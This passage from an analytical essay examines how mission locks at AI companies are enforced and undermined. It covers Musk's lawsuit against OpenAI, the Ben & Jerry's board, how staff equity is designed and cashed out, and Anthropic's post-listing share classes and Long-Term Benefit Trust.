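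In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to freeze OpenAI's restructuring during the case. She said the balance would "certainly tip toward plaintiffs" if Musk's donations had created a trust. If they had not, he had no right to bring the challenge. A law professor who spoke to Fortune (2025) compared Musk to a parent trying to control a grown child's choice of career. In January 2026 the judge let the case go to trial and held that Musk could sue even though he had donated through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

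Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, leaving his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He sought up to $134 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm (Fortune, 2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and undo the for-profit structure.

After three weeks of evidence, the jury took two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on 18 May 2026 and dismissed both claims. The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). The appeal will probably be difficult, because the verdict rested on findings of fact, which appeal courts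 seldom overturn. In July the judge made an order that could revive his competition claims (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims concern OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft, and winning them would do little to enforce the mission.

The time limit for suing is a serious problem for any lock that a company loosens in stages. OpenAI set up its capped-profit partnership in 2019, took more money from Microsoft over several years and removed the cap in 2025. A donor who sues at the first step may have trouble proving harm, but may miss the deadline by waiting until the change is obvious. A founder could reduce the problem with a term in the original gift that treats each later change as a separate breach, though a court might not accept it.

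OpenAI's lawyer called the case a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk's ownership of a rival and xAI's quiet change of status make him a doubtful guardian of OpenAI's mission. But few people without a rival's motive could have paid for the case. The case also forced the disclosure of evidence that neither attorney general had published, including Brockman's stake and much of the testimony about the 2023 board crisis.

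### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

When Unilever, the consumer goods group, bought the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the sale agreement created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. The board could choose its own successors and sue to enforce the agreement. Unilever owned all the shares, controlled the finances and appointed the chief executive.

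For two decades this worked better than many people expected, perhaps because the brand's politics helped sell ice cream. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded in 2022 by selling the Israeli business to its local licensee, who kept the products on sale there. The independent board sued, but a judge refused to block the deal because the board had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement by silencing its statements about Gaza. It later said Unilever had removed the chief executive over the brand's activism.

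Ben & Jerry's board had no say over who owned the company. Unilever moved Ben & Jerry's into its ice cream division, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which it spun off in December 2025. The founders had asked for the brand to become independent instead, and one of them, Jerry Greenfield, had already resigned in protest. Within weeks of the split, Magnum introduced a nine-year limit on board service, which disqualified the board's long-serving chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had led the fight with Unilever.

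Without the contract, Unilever could have closed the board quickly. Instead, it had to negotiate, pay lawyers and defend itself in public for years. But a court that finds a breach of contract will often award money, which is of little use to a board that wants to stop a product from being sold. The owner also had many ways to weaken the board without clearly breaking the agreement. A founder who wants to rely on a contract should at least make sure that the owner can't change the qualifications for the people who enforce it.

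### Choosing an enforcer

Anyone enforcing the charter needs a reason to act, a way to learn what the company is doing, and enough money for a long court case. Each potential enforcer considered here lacks at least one of these.

| Enforcer | Likely motive | Information | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC shareholders | Usually their own returns | A report every two years and records they can demand | Their own, with little to gain if the mission wins |
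| Attorney general | Public duty, but also votes and local jobs | Extensive during a review, patchy afterwards | Public funds, unless the company agrees to pay |
| Donor or rival | A broken promise or a commercial advantage | Whatever a court orders the company to hand over | Ample only if the plaintiff is very rich |
| Independent board with a contract | The mission, if it can choose its own members | Depends on the owner | Often depends on the owner too |

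Employees who own shares in a listed PBC have better information than anyone else in the table. They may learn of a skipped safety review months before a regulator does. But an employee who sued would be trying to lower the value of her own and her colleagues' shares, and would probably have to resign.

A founder could give a small independent charity the right to enforce the lock. At a listed PBC, the charity would need only $2 million of shares to sue over the balancing duty. If removing the lock raised the share price by 25%, the charity would gain $500,000, too little to tempt most boards. At a private company worth $400 billion, it would need a 2% stake worth $8 billion, and the same rise would earn it $2 billion, so a contract that lets it sue without owning shares would be safer. The charity would also need its own budget and a more specific rule to enforce than the balancing duty.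 A court can easily tell whether a company released a model without its safety committee's approval, but it will rarely overrule directors who say they weighed all the interests and decided in favor of profit.

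## How staff shares are designed, voted and cashed out

The terms of an employee's shares determine what she would lose by defending the mission lock and gain by helping to remove it. A founder can set those terms much more easily before anyone is rich than change them later. Each of the five main choices affects at least one of the three ways staff equity can undo a lock: votes, threats to leave, and a financial interest shared with managers.

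### Shares to sell or a share of profits

Suppose the $400 billion company in the earlier example had promised its 4,000 staff 20% of each year's profit, roughly like John Lewis's bonus, instead of 20% of its shares. They would then gain nothing from a $500 billion offer to buy the company without its mission lock, whereas with shares they would gain an average of $5 million each.

Staff have much the same reason to dislike smaller sacrifices whether they hold shares or receive a share of profits. Suppose the board delays a product for safety reasons and loses $5 billion of profit. Staff on a profit share lose $250,000 each, and staff with shares lose about the same if the company's value also falls by $5 billion. A profit share removes the reward for selling the company, but managers and staff still gain from each profitable compromise.

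It also does little to stop people leaving. An employee has no unvested shares to forfeit, so a rival has to match only her future pay.

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, has used a scheme between the two for more than twenty years. Its employees buy "virtual shares" at a price based on the company's net assets. The shares pay dividends and rise in value with the assets, but staff can't sell them to outsiders. Huawei buys them back when people leave, though long-serving staff who retire can keep them.

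A trade union committee owns about 99% of Huawei's parent company, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, owns the rest. Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that staff therefore have a contract rather than ownership, and would have no claim on the union's assets if it were dissolved. Huawei replied that holders of virtual shares elect the representatives who choose its board. Either way, employees have no shares they could sell to a bidder, and Ren can veto some decisions. The arrangement depends on steady profits, so a company still losing billions of dollars a year would struggle to recruit with it.

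### Votes for staff, for a trustee or for nobody

Non-voting shares stop staff from voting to remove the mission lock, but staff can still leave, and they still want a higher share price. They also can't use their votes to defend the mission if investors try to abandon it. A company can separate the staff's votes from their financial stake. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes an employee share class that votes only on certain limited matters and has no economic rights.

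Goldman Sachs made its partners vote together when it listed its shares in 1999. They hold a preliminary vote before each shareholders' meeting, and all must then vote their shares as the majority chose. Such a rule could help staff with 30% of a company's votes block an amendment, but it also gives the largest holders great power. In the company with 4,000 staff, the 400 largest holders own 75% of the staff's shares, so they could commit the other employees' votes to removing the lock.

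In an ESOP, a trustee holds the shares, and US law pushes the trustee towards the highest bid. Trustees must act solely in the interest of the plan's participants, to provide them with benefits. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that this means financial benefits such as retirement income, not any non-financial benefits staff may get from owning their employer. Suppose an appraiser values a brewery at $250 million and a buyer offers $375 million. The trustee can refuse if she has good reason to think the shares will be worth more in the long run, but not just because the buyer would drop the brewery's environmental work.

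John Lewis's chairman said in 1999 that the trust existed for future staff as well as current ones. An ESOP trustee, by contrast, has no duty to future staff, who have the most to lose from a sale.

New Belgium, the Colorado brewer of Fat Tire beer, was the first American craft brewery to become an ESOP, according to NCEO's *The End of Employee Ownership at New Belgium Brewing*. *We the Owners NBB Case Study 2025* (2025), from Rutgers University, reports that co-founder Kim Jordan said she had begun sharing equity with workers in 1995. In November 2019 the company agreed to sell itself to a subsidiary of the Japanese brewer Kirin. Forbes put the price at $350 million to $400 million, according to Good Beer Hunting's *With Potential Sale, New Belgium Set to Be Foundation for Kirin Holdings’* (2019). Human rights campaigners objected because Kirin ran breweries in Myanmar with a company owned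 by the army. The sale required the staff's approval, which they gave that December.

In a letter quoted in Brewbound's *New Belgium to be Acquired by Kirin-Owned Lion Little World Beverages*, Jordan wrote that more than 300 employees would each receive over $100,000 in retirement money, some of them much more. She put the total paid to current and former staff over the life of the ESOP, including the sale, at nearly $190 million. If the price Forbes reported is right, at least $160 million of it went to others, presumably lenders and other sellers. The gain that persuaded employees to approve the sale may therefore have been much smaller than the price suggests.

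The staff may have cared about more than money when they voted. Jordan also said the company had struggled to balance the cash demands of the ESOP and selling shareholders against its need for more brewing capacity. But New Belgium had no rule sending the proceeds elsewhere, and its trustee would have found it hard to refuse a good price to protect the company's values.

### Market price or formula price

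A company can let investors set its share price, or calculate the price from its accounts using a formula. A formula price keeps shares affordable for recruits. It also gives managers and staff less reason to excite investors, because enthusiasm about the company's future doesn't raise its book value. The drawback is that owners gain far more by selling at the market price, as do members of cooperatives that repay only what members paid in.

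Goldman's partners repeatedly had to choose whether to list the firm. While it stayed private, retiring partners received roughly the book value of their capital, and the next generation benefited from the firm's name and clients without paying for them. In a partnership with a book value of $6 billion, a market value of $24 billion and 200 equal partners, a retiring partner would take out $30 million. If the partners listed the firm first, she would have shares worth $120 million, and the extra $90 million would come largely from what earlier partners had built and left behind.

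Goldman Sachs's partners rejected a listing in 1986 and 1996 but voted for one in 1998. The firm went public in May 1999, after 130 years as a partnership. At the offering price, the 221 partners' shares were worth an average of more than $60 million each. Former partners who had already withdrawn their capital got none of the premium. John Whitehead, a former co-head of the firm, thought the money had swayed many of the younger partners.

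Goldman also had a business reason to go public. Many partners had retired after a bad year in 1994 and withdrawn a lot of capital, which public shareholders can't do. Goldman had no mission lock to break, but its listing shows how weak a custom of passing value to the next generation is when the current generation has all the votes and can keep the money. An asset lock on the difference between book value and market value would have removed most of the temptation to go public.

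Formula prices also depend on who controls the formula. Two former Huawei employees sued and lost after the company bought back their shares in 2002 for what they had paid, although its net assets had grown. If managers can set a low price for leavers, they can use it to punish critics.

### Selling to anyone or only back to the company

If staff can sell their shares to anyone, their votes gradually pass to investors who may not care about the mission. Requiring staff to sell their shares back to the company keeps the votes inside it, but the company then needs cash whenever someone with a large holding leaves.

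Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an American research and engineering contractor, ran an internal market for its shares for decades. Its board set the price with a formula that included a "market factor", which the board also chose. The company had the first right to buy any shares that staff wanted to sell, and it could buy back shares from staff who left. A 1994 SAIC staff guide listed working capital for the company and liquidity for its owners as one of the share programme's aims, though the company reduced its working capital whenever it bought shares.

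By 2005, SAIC had spent $2.5 billion over five years buying back shares, when its annual revenue was about $7 billion, according to Nextgov's *SAIC to go public* (2005). Its chief executive, Kenneth Dahlberg, wrote to staff that the money should be paying for growth and acquisitions. The company's listing in October 2006 raised about $1.1 billion, which would have covered only about two years of buybacks at the earlier rate, but it allowed departing staff to sell their shares on the stock market instead of back to the company.

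SAIC tried to keep its staff in control by giving their shares ten votes each, while new public shares had one. After the listing, current and former staff owned about 80% of the company and the public about 20%, so the public had only 2.4% of the votes. But SAIC gave up its right to buy departing employees' shares, and staff shares lost their extra votes when sold on the market. In 2009 SAIC turned the remaining ten-vote shares into ordinary ones, ending the staff's special voting power after about three years.

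Buying out departing staff costs more as a company succeeds and its share price rises. If OpenAI's staff hold about $250 billion of its equity, as estimated earlier, and people with 5% of that leave each year, buying them out would cost $12.5 billion a year. A walkout would be worse. If a tenth of the staff left the $400 billion company together, buying them out would cost $8 billion when the company could least afford it. A founder who wants buybacks should give the company the right to buy shares back without obliging it to, or let it pay over several years.

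Tender offers are a compromise in which the company chooses outside investors to buy staff shares. The company saves cash and can keep hostile investors out, but the buyers gain some power over it because staff come to depend on the next sale. Thrive Capital used that power in 2023, when it put its purchase of OpenAI staff shares on hold after the board dismissed Sam Altman.

### Cashing out at once or on a schedule

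Suppose an employee holds $20 million of shares, and a decision by the board halves the price for three months. If her only chance to sell falls in those three months, the decision costs her $10 million. If she sells a twentieth of her holding every quarter, it costs her $500,000. Frequent small sales therefore give staff much less reason to revolt over a decision that lowers the price temporarily, but they don't reduce the cost of one that lowers it permanently.

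A schedule also gives staff a reason to stay if they forfeit shares by leaving, but not if they have only agreed to wait before selling. Goldman's partners couldn't sell most of their shares for three years after the listing, and SAIC released staff shares in stages over about a year. SAIC's staff asked why it was restricting sales and whether they could protect themselves by hedging (SAIC, 2006).

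Anthropic is allowing its shares to be sold in stages. On the first day of trading, directors, officers, and current and former staff and consultants, but not the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $26 billion at the listing price. Another 303 million can be sold from 15 December, and three more batches totalling about a billion follow by 2 February. These later batches also include shares that business partners may hold. A further 1.7 billion can be sold just after the company reports its 2026 results.

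Staggering the dates when staff can sell shares keeps the price on any one day from determining how much everyone makes. But tying those dates to financial results gives thousands of people a reason to want good figures that week, and to resent a safety decision announced just before it. Fixed calendar dates would avoid this, although they could fall in the period before results when companies usually restrict insiders' trading because staff may know what the results contain.

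Waiting to sell shares also carries a risk. Shares in the AI chip maker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt employees who had held on to them, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Staff who have lost half their savings may be less patient with a board that gives up revenue for the mission.

### Staff sales at OpenAI and Anthropic

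Both companies have let staff sell before a listing, in larger amounts each time.

| Sale | Company valuation | Amount | Limit per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2024 | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | $10 million |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $61.5 billion | Not public | $2 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | $30 million |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | $350 billion | Less than $6 billion | Not public |

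OpenAI's limits on share sales favoured current employees over former ones. In the 2024 sale, at $210 a share, current employees could each sell up to $10 million of stock, but former employees were guaranteed the chance to sell only $2 million, according to Fortune. An employee with $10 million to sell who was thinking of resigning in protest would have had a reason to wait until the sale was over, because leaving earlier could have reduced the amount they could sell by up to $8 million.

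Thrive, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX were among the buyers when OpenAI staff sold shares in October 2025 (Ghaffary, 2025, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*). OpenAI had tripled the limit per seller to $30 million at investors' request, and sellers had to have held their shares for at least two years. More than 600 people sold, and about 75 of them reached the limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. The other sellers averaged at most $8.3 million each.

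Staff did not sell everything they could. OpenAI authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, and staff sold about two-thirds of that, according to Barchart. Anthropic's sale in early 2026 was open to current and former staff with at least a year's service (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*). Employees sold less than the $6 billion investors wanted because they were holding on to shares ahead of the listing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*.

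Employees who kept their shares gained by waiting. At the listing price Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, roughly three times its valuation in the earlier sale, though each share rose by less because the company issued new shares in between. An employee who holds on because she expects a higher price still has her whole financial interest in that price, and she has just seen how profitable holding can be, so her decision to wait shouldn't be taken as loyalty to the mission.

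OpenAI has also stopped making new employees wait for their first shares to vest. It cut the waiting period from a year to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December. The change helps with hiring, since recruits no longer risk getting no shares if they lose their jobs in the first few months. It also lets an employee who soon finds she disagrees with how the company treats its mission leave with some shares, though she still forfeits most of her award.

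### Giving shares away

Some staff at both companies want to give much of their equity to charity. At OpenAI they needed the company's permission. In November 2025 the company told current and former staff that they could again donate eligible shares, about 18 months after it had first told them to expect a donation round, according to HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025). Some employees' six-figure grants from 2019 could by then be worth millions of dollars to a charity. A mission-locked company has little reason to retain control over whether staff can donate, and a fixed right to donate vested shares would stop managers from favouring donors they like.

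Anthropic matched its employees' donations of shares. It offered to donate three shares for each one that early employees gave, on up to half of their equity. For later recruits, the match was one for one, on up to a quarter of their equity.

Like the pledge by Anthropic's founders, these donations leave people with an interest in a high share price, and matching can strengthen it. An early employee with $10 million of shares who donates half of them under the three-for-one terms keeps $5 million, and charities get $20 million. If removing the lock would raise the share price by 25%, she gains $1.25 million instead of $2.5 million, but her charities gain $5 million if they still hold the shares. If she cares as much about them as about herself, the price rise is worth $6.25 million to her, two and a half times what it was worth before she donated.

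A charity that sells donated shares immediately no longer gains if the share price later rises. A founder could therefore offer a more generous match to people who give early, on condition that the charity sells within a few months. This would leave the charities with less money if the price kept rising, and donors who expect it to rise would probably object.

### Whether early cash-out frees people to act on conscience

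The argument for letting staff sell shares early is that financial security makes it easier to act on principle. A researcher with a mortgage and $20 million of unsaleable shares may keep quiet about a skipped safety review. If she has sold $5 million worth, she can resign, pay for a lawyer and wait years for another job. She also depends less on the next sale, so she has less to lose if the board upsets investors.

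The case against early sales is that most leave staff with a great deal still to gain. An OpenAI employee with $100 million of shares who sold the $30 million maximum in October 2025 still had $70 million, and a 25% rise would bring her another $17.5 million. She has also learned that the company will arrange further sales at higher prices if things go well. A limit per person makes this problem worse among the richest staff, who often have the most influence over managers. Early sales may also give the people who care most about the mission enough money to leave.

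Events at OpenAI fit both arguments. The company had held tender offers before November 2023, so some employees signed the letter against the board even though they were already well off. Several safety researchers left in 2024, after the delayed share sale at an $86 billion valuation went through. The money may have made it easier for them to leave, but OpenAI was also closing their teams.

No published study appears to test whether staff who have cashed out are more willing to put a company's mission ahead of its share price. The nearest evidence is about whether they stay. Shai Bernstein, an economist, compared American technology firms that listed on the stock market with firms that filed to list and then withdrew. Inventors were more likely to leave the firms that listed, and the patents of those who stayed were less original. But a listing changes much more than staff wealth, including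 how closely investors watch the managers.

Studies of lottery winners isolate the effect of money better. In Sweden, David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' annual earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $1 million would earn roughly $10,000 less a year. This suggests that moderate wealth alone doesn't make many people give up work. But it is weak evidence about the effect of a $30 million payout, and no evidence about whether winners became braver at work.

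OpenAI could run a much better test with its own records. Under its two-year rule, employees whose shares were slightly too new couldn't sell in October 2025, while otherwise similar colleagues could. Comparing how many in each group later resigned over safety, raised formal concerns or signed public letters would show whether the money influenced them, though the groups might be too small for a firm answer. The company would also have to let someone independent see the data.

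## A worked assessment: Anthropic after its November 2026 stock market listing

Anthropic's listing gave its shares a public price and brought new voting rules into force, so the company can now be assessed on the same questions as other companies, using real numbers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public offering and a private sale to business partners raised nearly $120 billion. A trust elects most of the directors, and the co-founders decide most other shareholder votes.

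### The trust before the listing

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They choose directors and give advice to help ensure that the company balances profit against its stated public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

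At first the trustees could elect one director, and that number was due to grow to a majority of the board by September 2027 at the latest. Anthropic regarded the trust as an experiment, so it also let a supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grew with the trust's power. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses an AI model to check its entries, shareholders had two ways to make such a change by late 2025. One required the consent of holders of 75% of the founders' voting stock, and the other required 85% of all the voting power. Anyone with slightly more than 15% of the votes could have blocked a change under the second.

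In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's but highlighted the investors' power to terminate the trust. By October that power was no longer in the charter. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found no clause in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares needed the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. The writer inferred that any way of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

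The trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, according to Zinner. Its appointees first made up a majority on 14 April, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, gave a qualified yes ("Kinda") to the question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

Doubt was reasonable. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's appointees, resigned in May, and loops reported on 7 October that his seat was still empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so for about five months the other three could outvote all of the trust's appointees. The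 trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

The trust elects four directors, but one of those appointments needs an additional approval, as a chart in Zinner's article shows. If that approval were refused, the trustees could fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority. Anyone copying this design should let the trustees fill a majority of seats alone. The charter should also give them a deadline for replacing a director who leaves.

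### Five classes of share

The new charter splits money and votes among five kinds of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim to money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Full | One per share, adding up to 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Full | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
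| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, from a single share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |

The general vote covers almost everything that shareholders decide, including the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Issuing more Class A shares can't dilute the founders' 50.1%. In a passage of its filing that Lichtenberg quoted, Anthropic warned buyers of Class A stock that their votes would rarely change a result.

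Seven companies bought $26 billion of Class N stock in the private sale: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic's issued stock, so if either sold a large part of its stake, many new voters would join the general vote and share the same 49.9%.

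### Votes and money at $83 a share

The share counts support the valuation in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). According to Lichtenberg, the 846.8 million shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund were about 5% of the company before the listing, which implies a total of about 17 billion. Anthropic then sold 1.1 billion new shares to the public. If its partners paid the same price, they received another 300 million or so. That makes roughly 18.3 billion shares, worth $1.52 trillion at $83 each. If that total includes the 2.8 billion options and restricted stock units that staff have not yet converted into shares, the stock already issued is worth about $1.29 trillion.

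Subtracting staff awards and the non-voting shares held by Amazon, Google and the fund leaves roughly 10 billion Class A shares. The votes in the next table are based on that estimate.

| Holder | Shares | Value | Part of the company | Part of the general vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | 1.68 billion | $139 billion | 9% | About 58% |
| Staff options and restricted stock units | 2.8 billion | $232 billion | 15% | None yet |
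| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 billion | $94 billion | 6% | About 5% |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | 5% | None |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One | Nothing | None | None, but it elects four directors |

The founders' 58% consists of the Class F share's 50.1% and about 8 points from their own Class A shares. Staff also own some shares outright, so 15% understates their stake. If every award became a Class A share now, those shares would carry about 11% of the general vote, which would matter only if the founders were divided.

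These figures also give a rough estimate of the unlocking gain. If the share price rose by 10%, staff awards would be worth $23 billion more, an average of about $4.4 million for each of the roughly 5,300 employees. The typical employee would gain less than this average. Each founder would gain about $2 billion before any donations. The trustees would gain nothing if, as Anthropic says, they have no financial interest in the company.

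Nobody knows whether removing the lock would raise the share price. The shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, so investors were willing to pay more than the offer price for a company they can't control. A takeover at a large premium is hard to imagine at this size, since very few companies could raise $1.5 trillion. Temptation is more likely to arise in a series of smaller decisions, such as whether to release a profitable model that worries the safety staff.

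### The founders' pledge and the Public Benefit Fund

Once the seven founders have given away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to, they will own about 336 million shares, or less than 2% of the company. These would be worth $28 billion at the offer price. The founders' portion of the general vote would fall only from about 58% to about 52%, because the donations don't affect the Class F share.

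Lichtenberg noted that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. If all seven founders did that, they would together own about $2.8 billion of stock, under 0.2% of the company, and still control the general vote.

This gap between votes and money is partly an advantage for a mission lock, although it is usually a reason to worry, since managers with little at stake can waste other people's capital. A founder who keeps 2% of her shares has about $400 million at the offer price, so a 10% rise brings her $40 million instead of the $2 billion she would gain if she had kept them all. Most people would still consider $40 million a lot of money, but it probably has less effect on somebody who has already given away $19.5 billion. The timing of the founders' gifts matters a good deal, because until they give the shares away, a higher price still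 means more money for their causes.

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October, when public opinion was turning against AI (Rao, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, 2026). The fund began with 5% of the company, and the board can add up to 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a base level (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO*, 2026). If the base were $1.5 trillion, the board could add shares worth up to about $45 billion when Anthropic's value reached $2.25 trillion. But the board doesn't have to add anything, and at the time of the announcement Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund.

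The fund and earlier pledges together commit about 20% of Anthropic's shares to public benefit. The founders' pledges make up about 7 percentage points of this and the fund 5. Most of the rest presumably comes from staff donations and the company's matching donations.

Because the fund's shares are Class N, the people who run it can't vote to protect their wealth. The charity that owns most of Bosch can't vote its shares either, but OpenAI's foundation can. Anthropic's fund still gives the company's directors a respectable reason to prefer a high share price, because they can tell themselves that growth pays for good works. The fund would protect the mission lock better if its managers sold their shares steadily, for the same reason that charities should sell the shares employees donate.

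### Whether founders and staff can overrule the trust

The founders can't elect a majority of the board, however many general votes they control. But according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' votes come from Class E stock, which Anthropic describes as voting only on certain limited matters and Popular AI describes as voting on specified protections. In September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the plan as giving staff tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. These accounts are consistent if employees have the deciding vote when the founders and the trust disagree about the trust's own powers.

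Compared with the old override, this shifts power from investors to insiders. Under the 85% rule, a coalition that included outside investors could in principle have ended the trust, and a fund hoping to profit from that could have joined by buying shares. If Mowshowitz is right, buying shares no longer helps a fund end the trust. Employees' Class E stock pays no dividends and has no resale value, and the founders' company holds the only Class F share.

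The weakness of Class E is that its holders may still have a financial interest in how they vote. An employee's Class E share pays her nothing, but she may also own $20 million of options and ordinary stock. When she votes on whether to weaken the trust, she will know how the result could affect the stock price. At Bosch, the voting body has nothing to gain from a sale. Anthropic's trustees don't either, but under this reading they don't make the final decision.

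The outcome depends on both the threshold and how votes are counted. If each employee has one vote and the threshold is two-thirds of about 5,300 employees, the founders would need the support of 3,534 people. If votes are proportional to shareholdings, a few hundred early employees might be enough. A founder who wants to copy Class E should probably choose one vote per person, because that gives much more influence to newcomers, who hold the least stock and so have the least to gain.

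Slowing the vote would also help. At OpenAI in 2023, 97% of the staff signed a letter against the board within three days, which would have met any realistic voting threshold. A rule requiring employees to vote twice, six months apart and by secret ballot, would have given tempers time to cool and directors time to explain themselves. It would also have protected employees who felt pressured to sign.

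Staff could also use a vote of this kind to protect the trust. If the founders needed employees' consent to remove it, employees who had joined for the mission could refuse. This is the best argument for Class E, and it makes Anthropic unusual, since staff at most companies have no formal say over the purpose unless they own a lot of ordinary stock. But the OpenAI letter suggests that employees will usually side with a chief executive they trust over a board they hardly know, so Class E looks like a stronger check on the trust than on the founders.

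### If the founders disagree or leave

The seven founders vote their Class F share as a group, so four of them can decide how 50.1% of the general vote goes, even though those four own only about 5% of the company. If a majority can't agree, the share is split in proportion to the Class A vote, which leaves the decision to public investors and staff shareholders. For example, if the founders deadlock over a charter change and 60% of the Class A votes favour it, 60% of the Class F share also goes in favour, and the proposal gets 60% of the total.

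The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders then have the whole general vote, including any outsiders who have bought stock from Amazon, Google or other partners. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would keep their board seats.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That must be right about directors, because nobody would hold a block large enough to rival the trust's. It is less clear for charter amendments, because shareholders who care only about the share price would then hold the votes that the founders hold now, and an activist fund could buy more of them. The trust's safety would depend on whether any change to its powers still requires its consent, as it did under the charter loops examined. A founder writing a similar lock should make sure that this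 veto doesn't lapse along with the founders' votes.

The seven people each have billions of dollars and may leave on good terms to retire, start something else or spend their time giving money away. The share would disappear only after five of them had left, which could easily take twenty years or could happen in two.

### The case for founder control

The founders' supervoting stock was meant to guard against Anthropic's own shareholders, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). Dario Amodei reportedly owned only about 2% of the company at the time. Without the stock, investors who bought in for profit would have elected the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose and decided most other questions.

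In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain the risk of a takeover. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. A public benefit charter lets directors refuse such an offer. Anthropic's founders can also vote down a bid themselves, which is much stronger protection than the board's right to refuse.

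Founder control has become fairly common. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg reported. Since 1980, technology companies with two or more classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures suggest that founder control need not deter investors, and Anthropic's offering is a further sign of that. They don't show that founder control causes good results, because the best companies can insist on such terms.

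The trust and the founders can also restrain each other. If the trustees stopped caring about safety, or appointed directors who didn't care about it, the founders would still hold three seats and the general vote. If the founders began putting growth first, the trust's four directors could outvote them on the board. A single controlling body would have no such check, as the Guardian's journalists found when they opposed the Scott Trust.

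### What the critics object to

In October loops complained that neither the trust agreement nor a voting agreement that the trust seemed to have joined was public. Either could matter more than the charter, because the trust agreement might let some majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, and the voting agreement might commit the trustees to appoint certain kinds of director. loops thought Anthropic might publish both as part of the listing, but argued that a company whose stated purpose is to benefit humanity should have done so already. That seems right, since keeping these terms secret has no obvious benefit for the mission and prevents outsiders from judging how hard the trust is to remove.

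Vacancies are a less dramatic complaint but perhaps a more revealing one. The trust has five places, and one was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. The trustees fill places by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Four trustees can tie, and the empty board seat in 2026 gave the chief executive the deciding vote. A body that exists to supervise a company worth over $1 trillion should be able to fill vacancies in less than five months.

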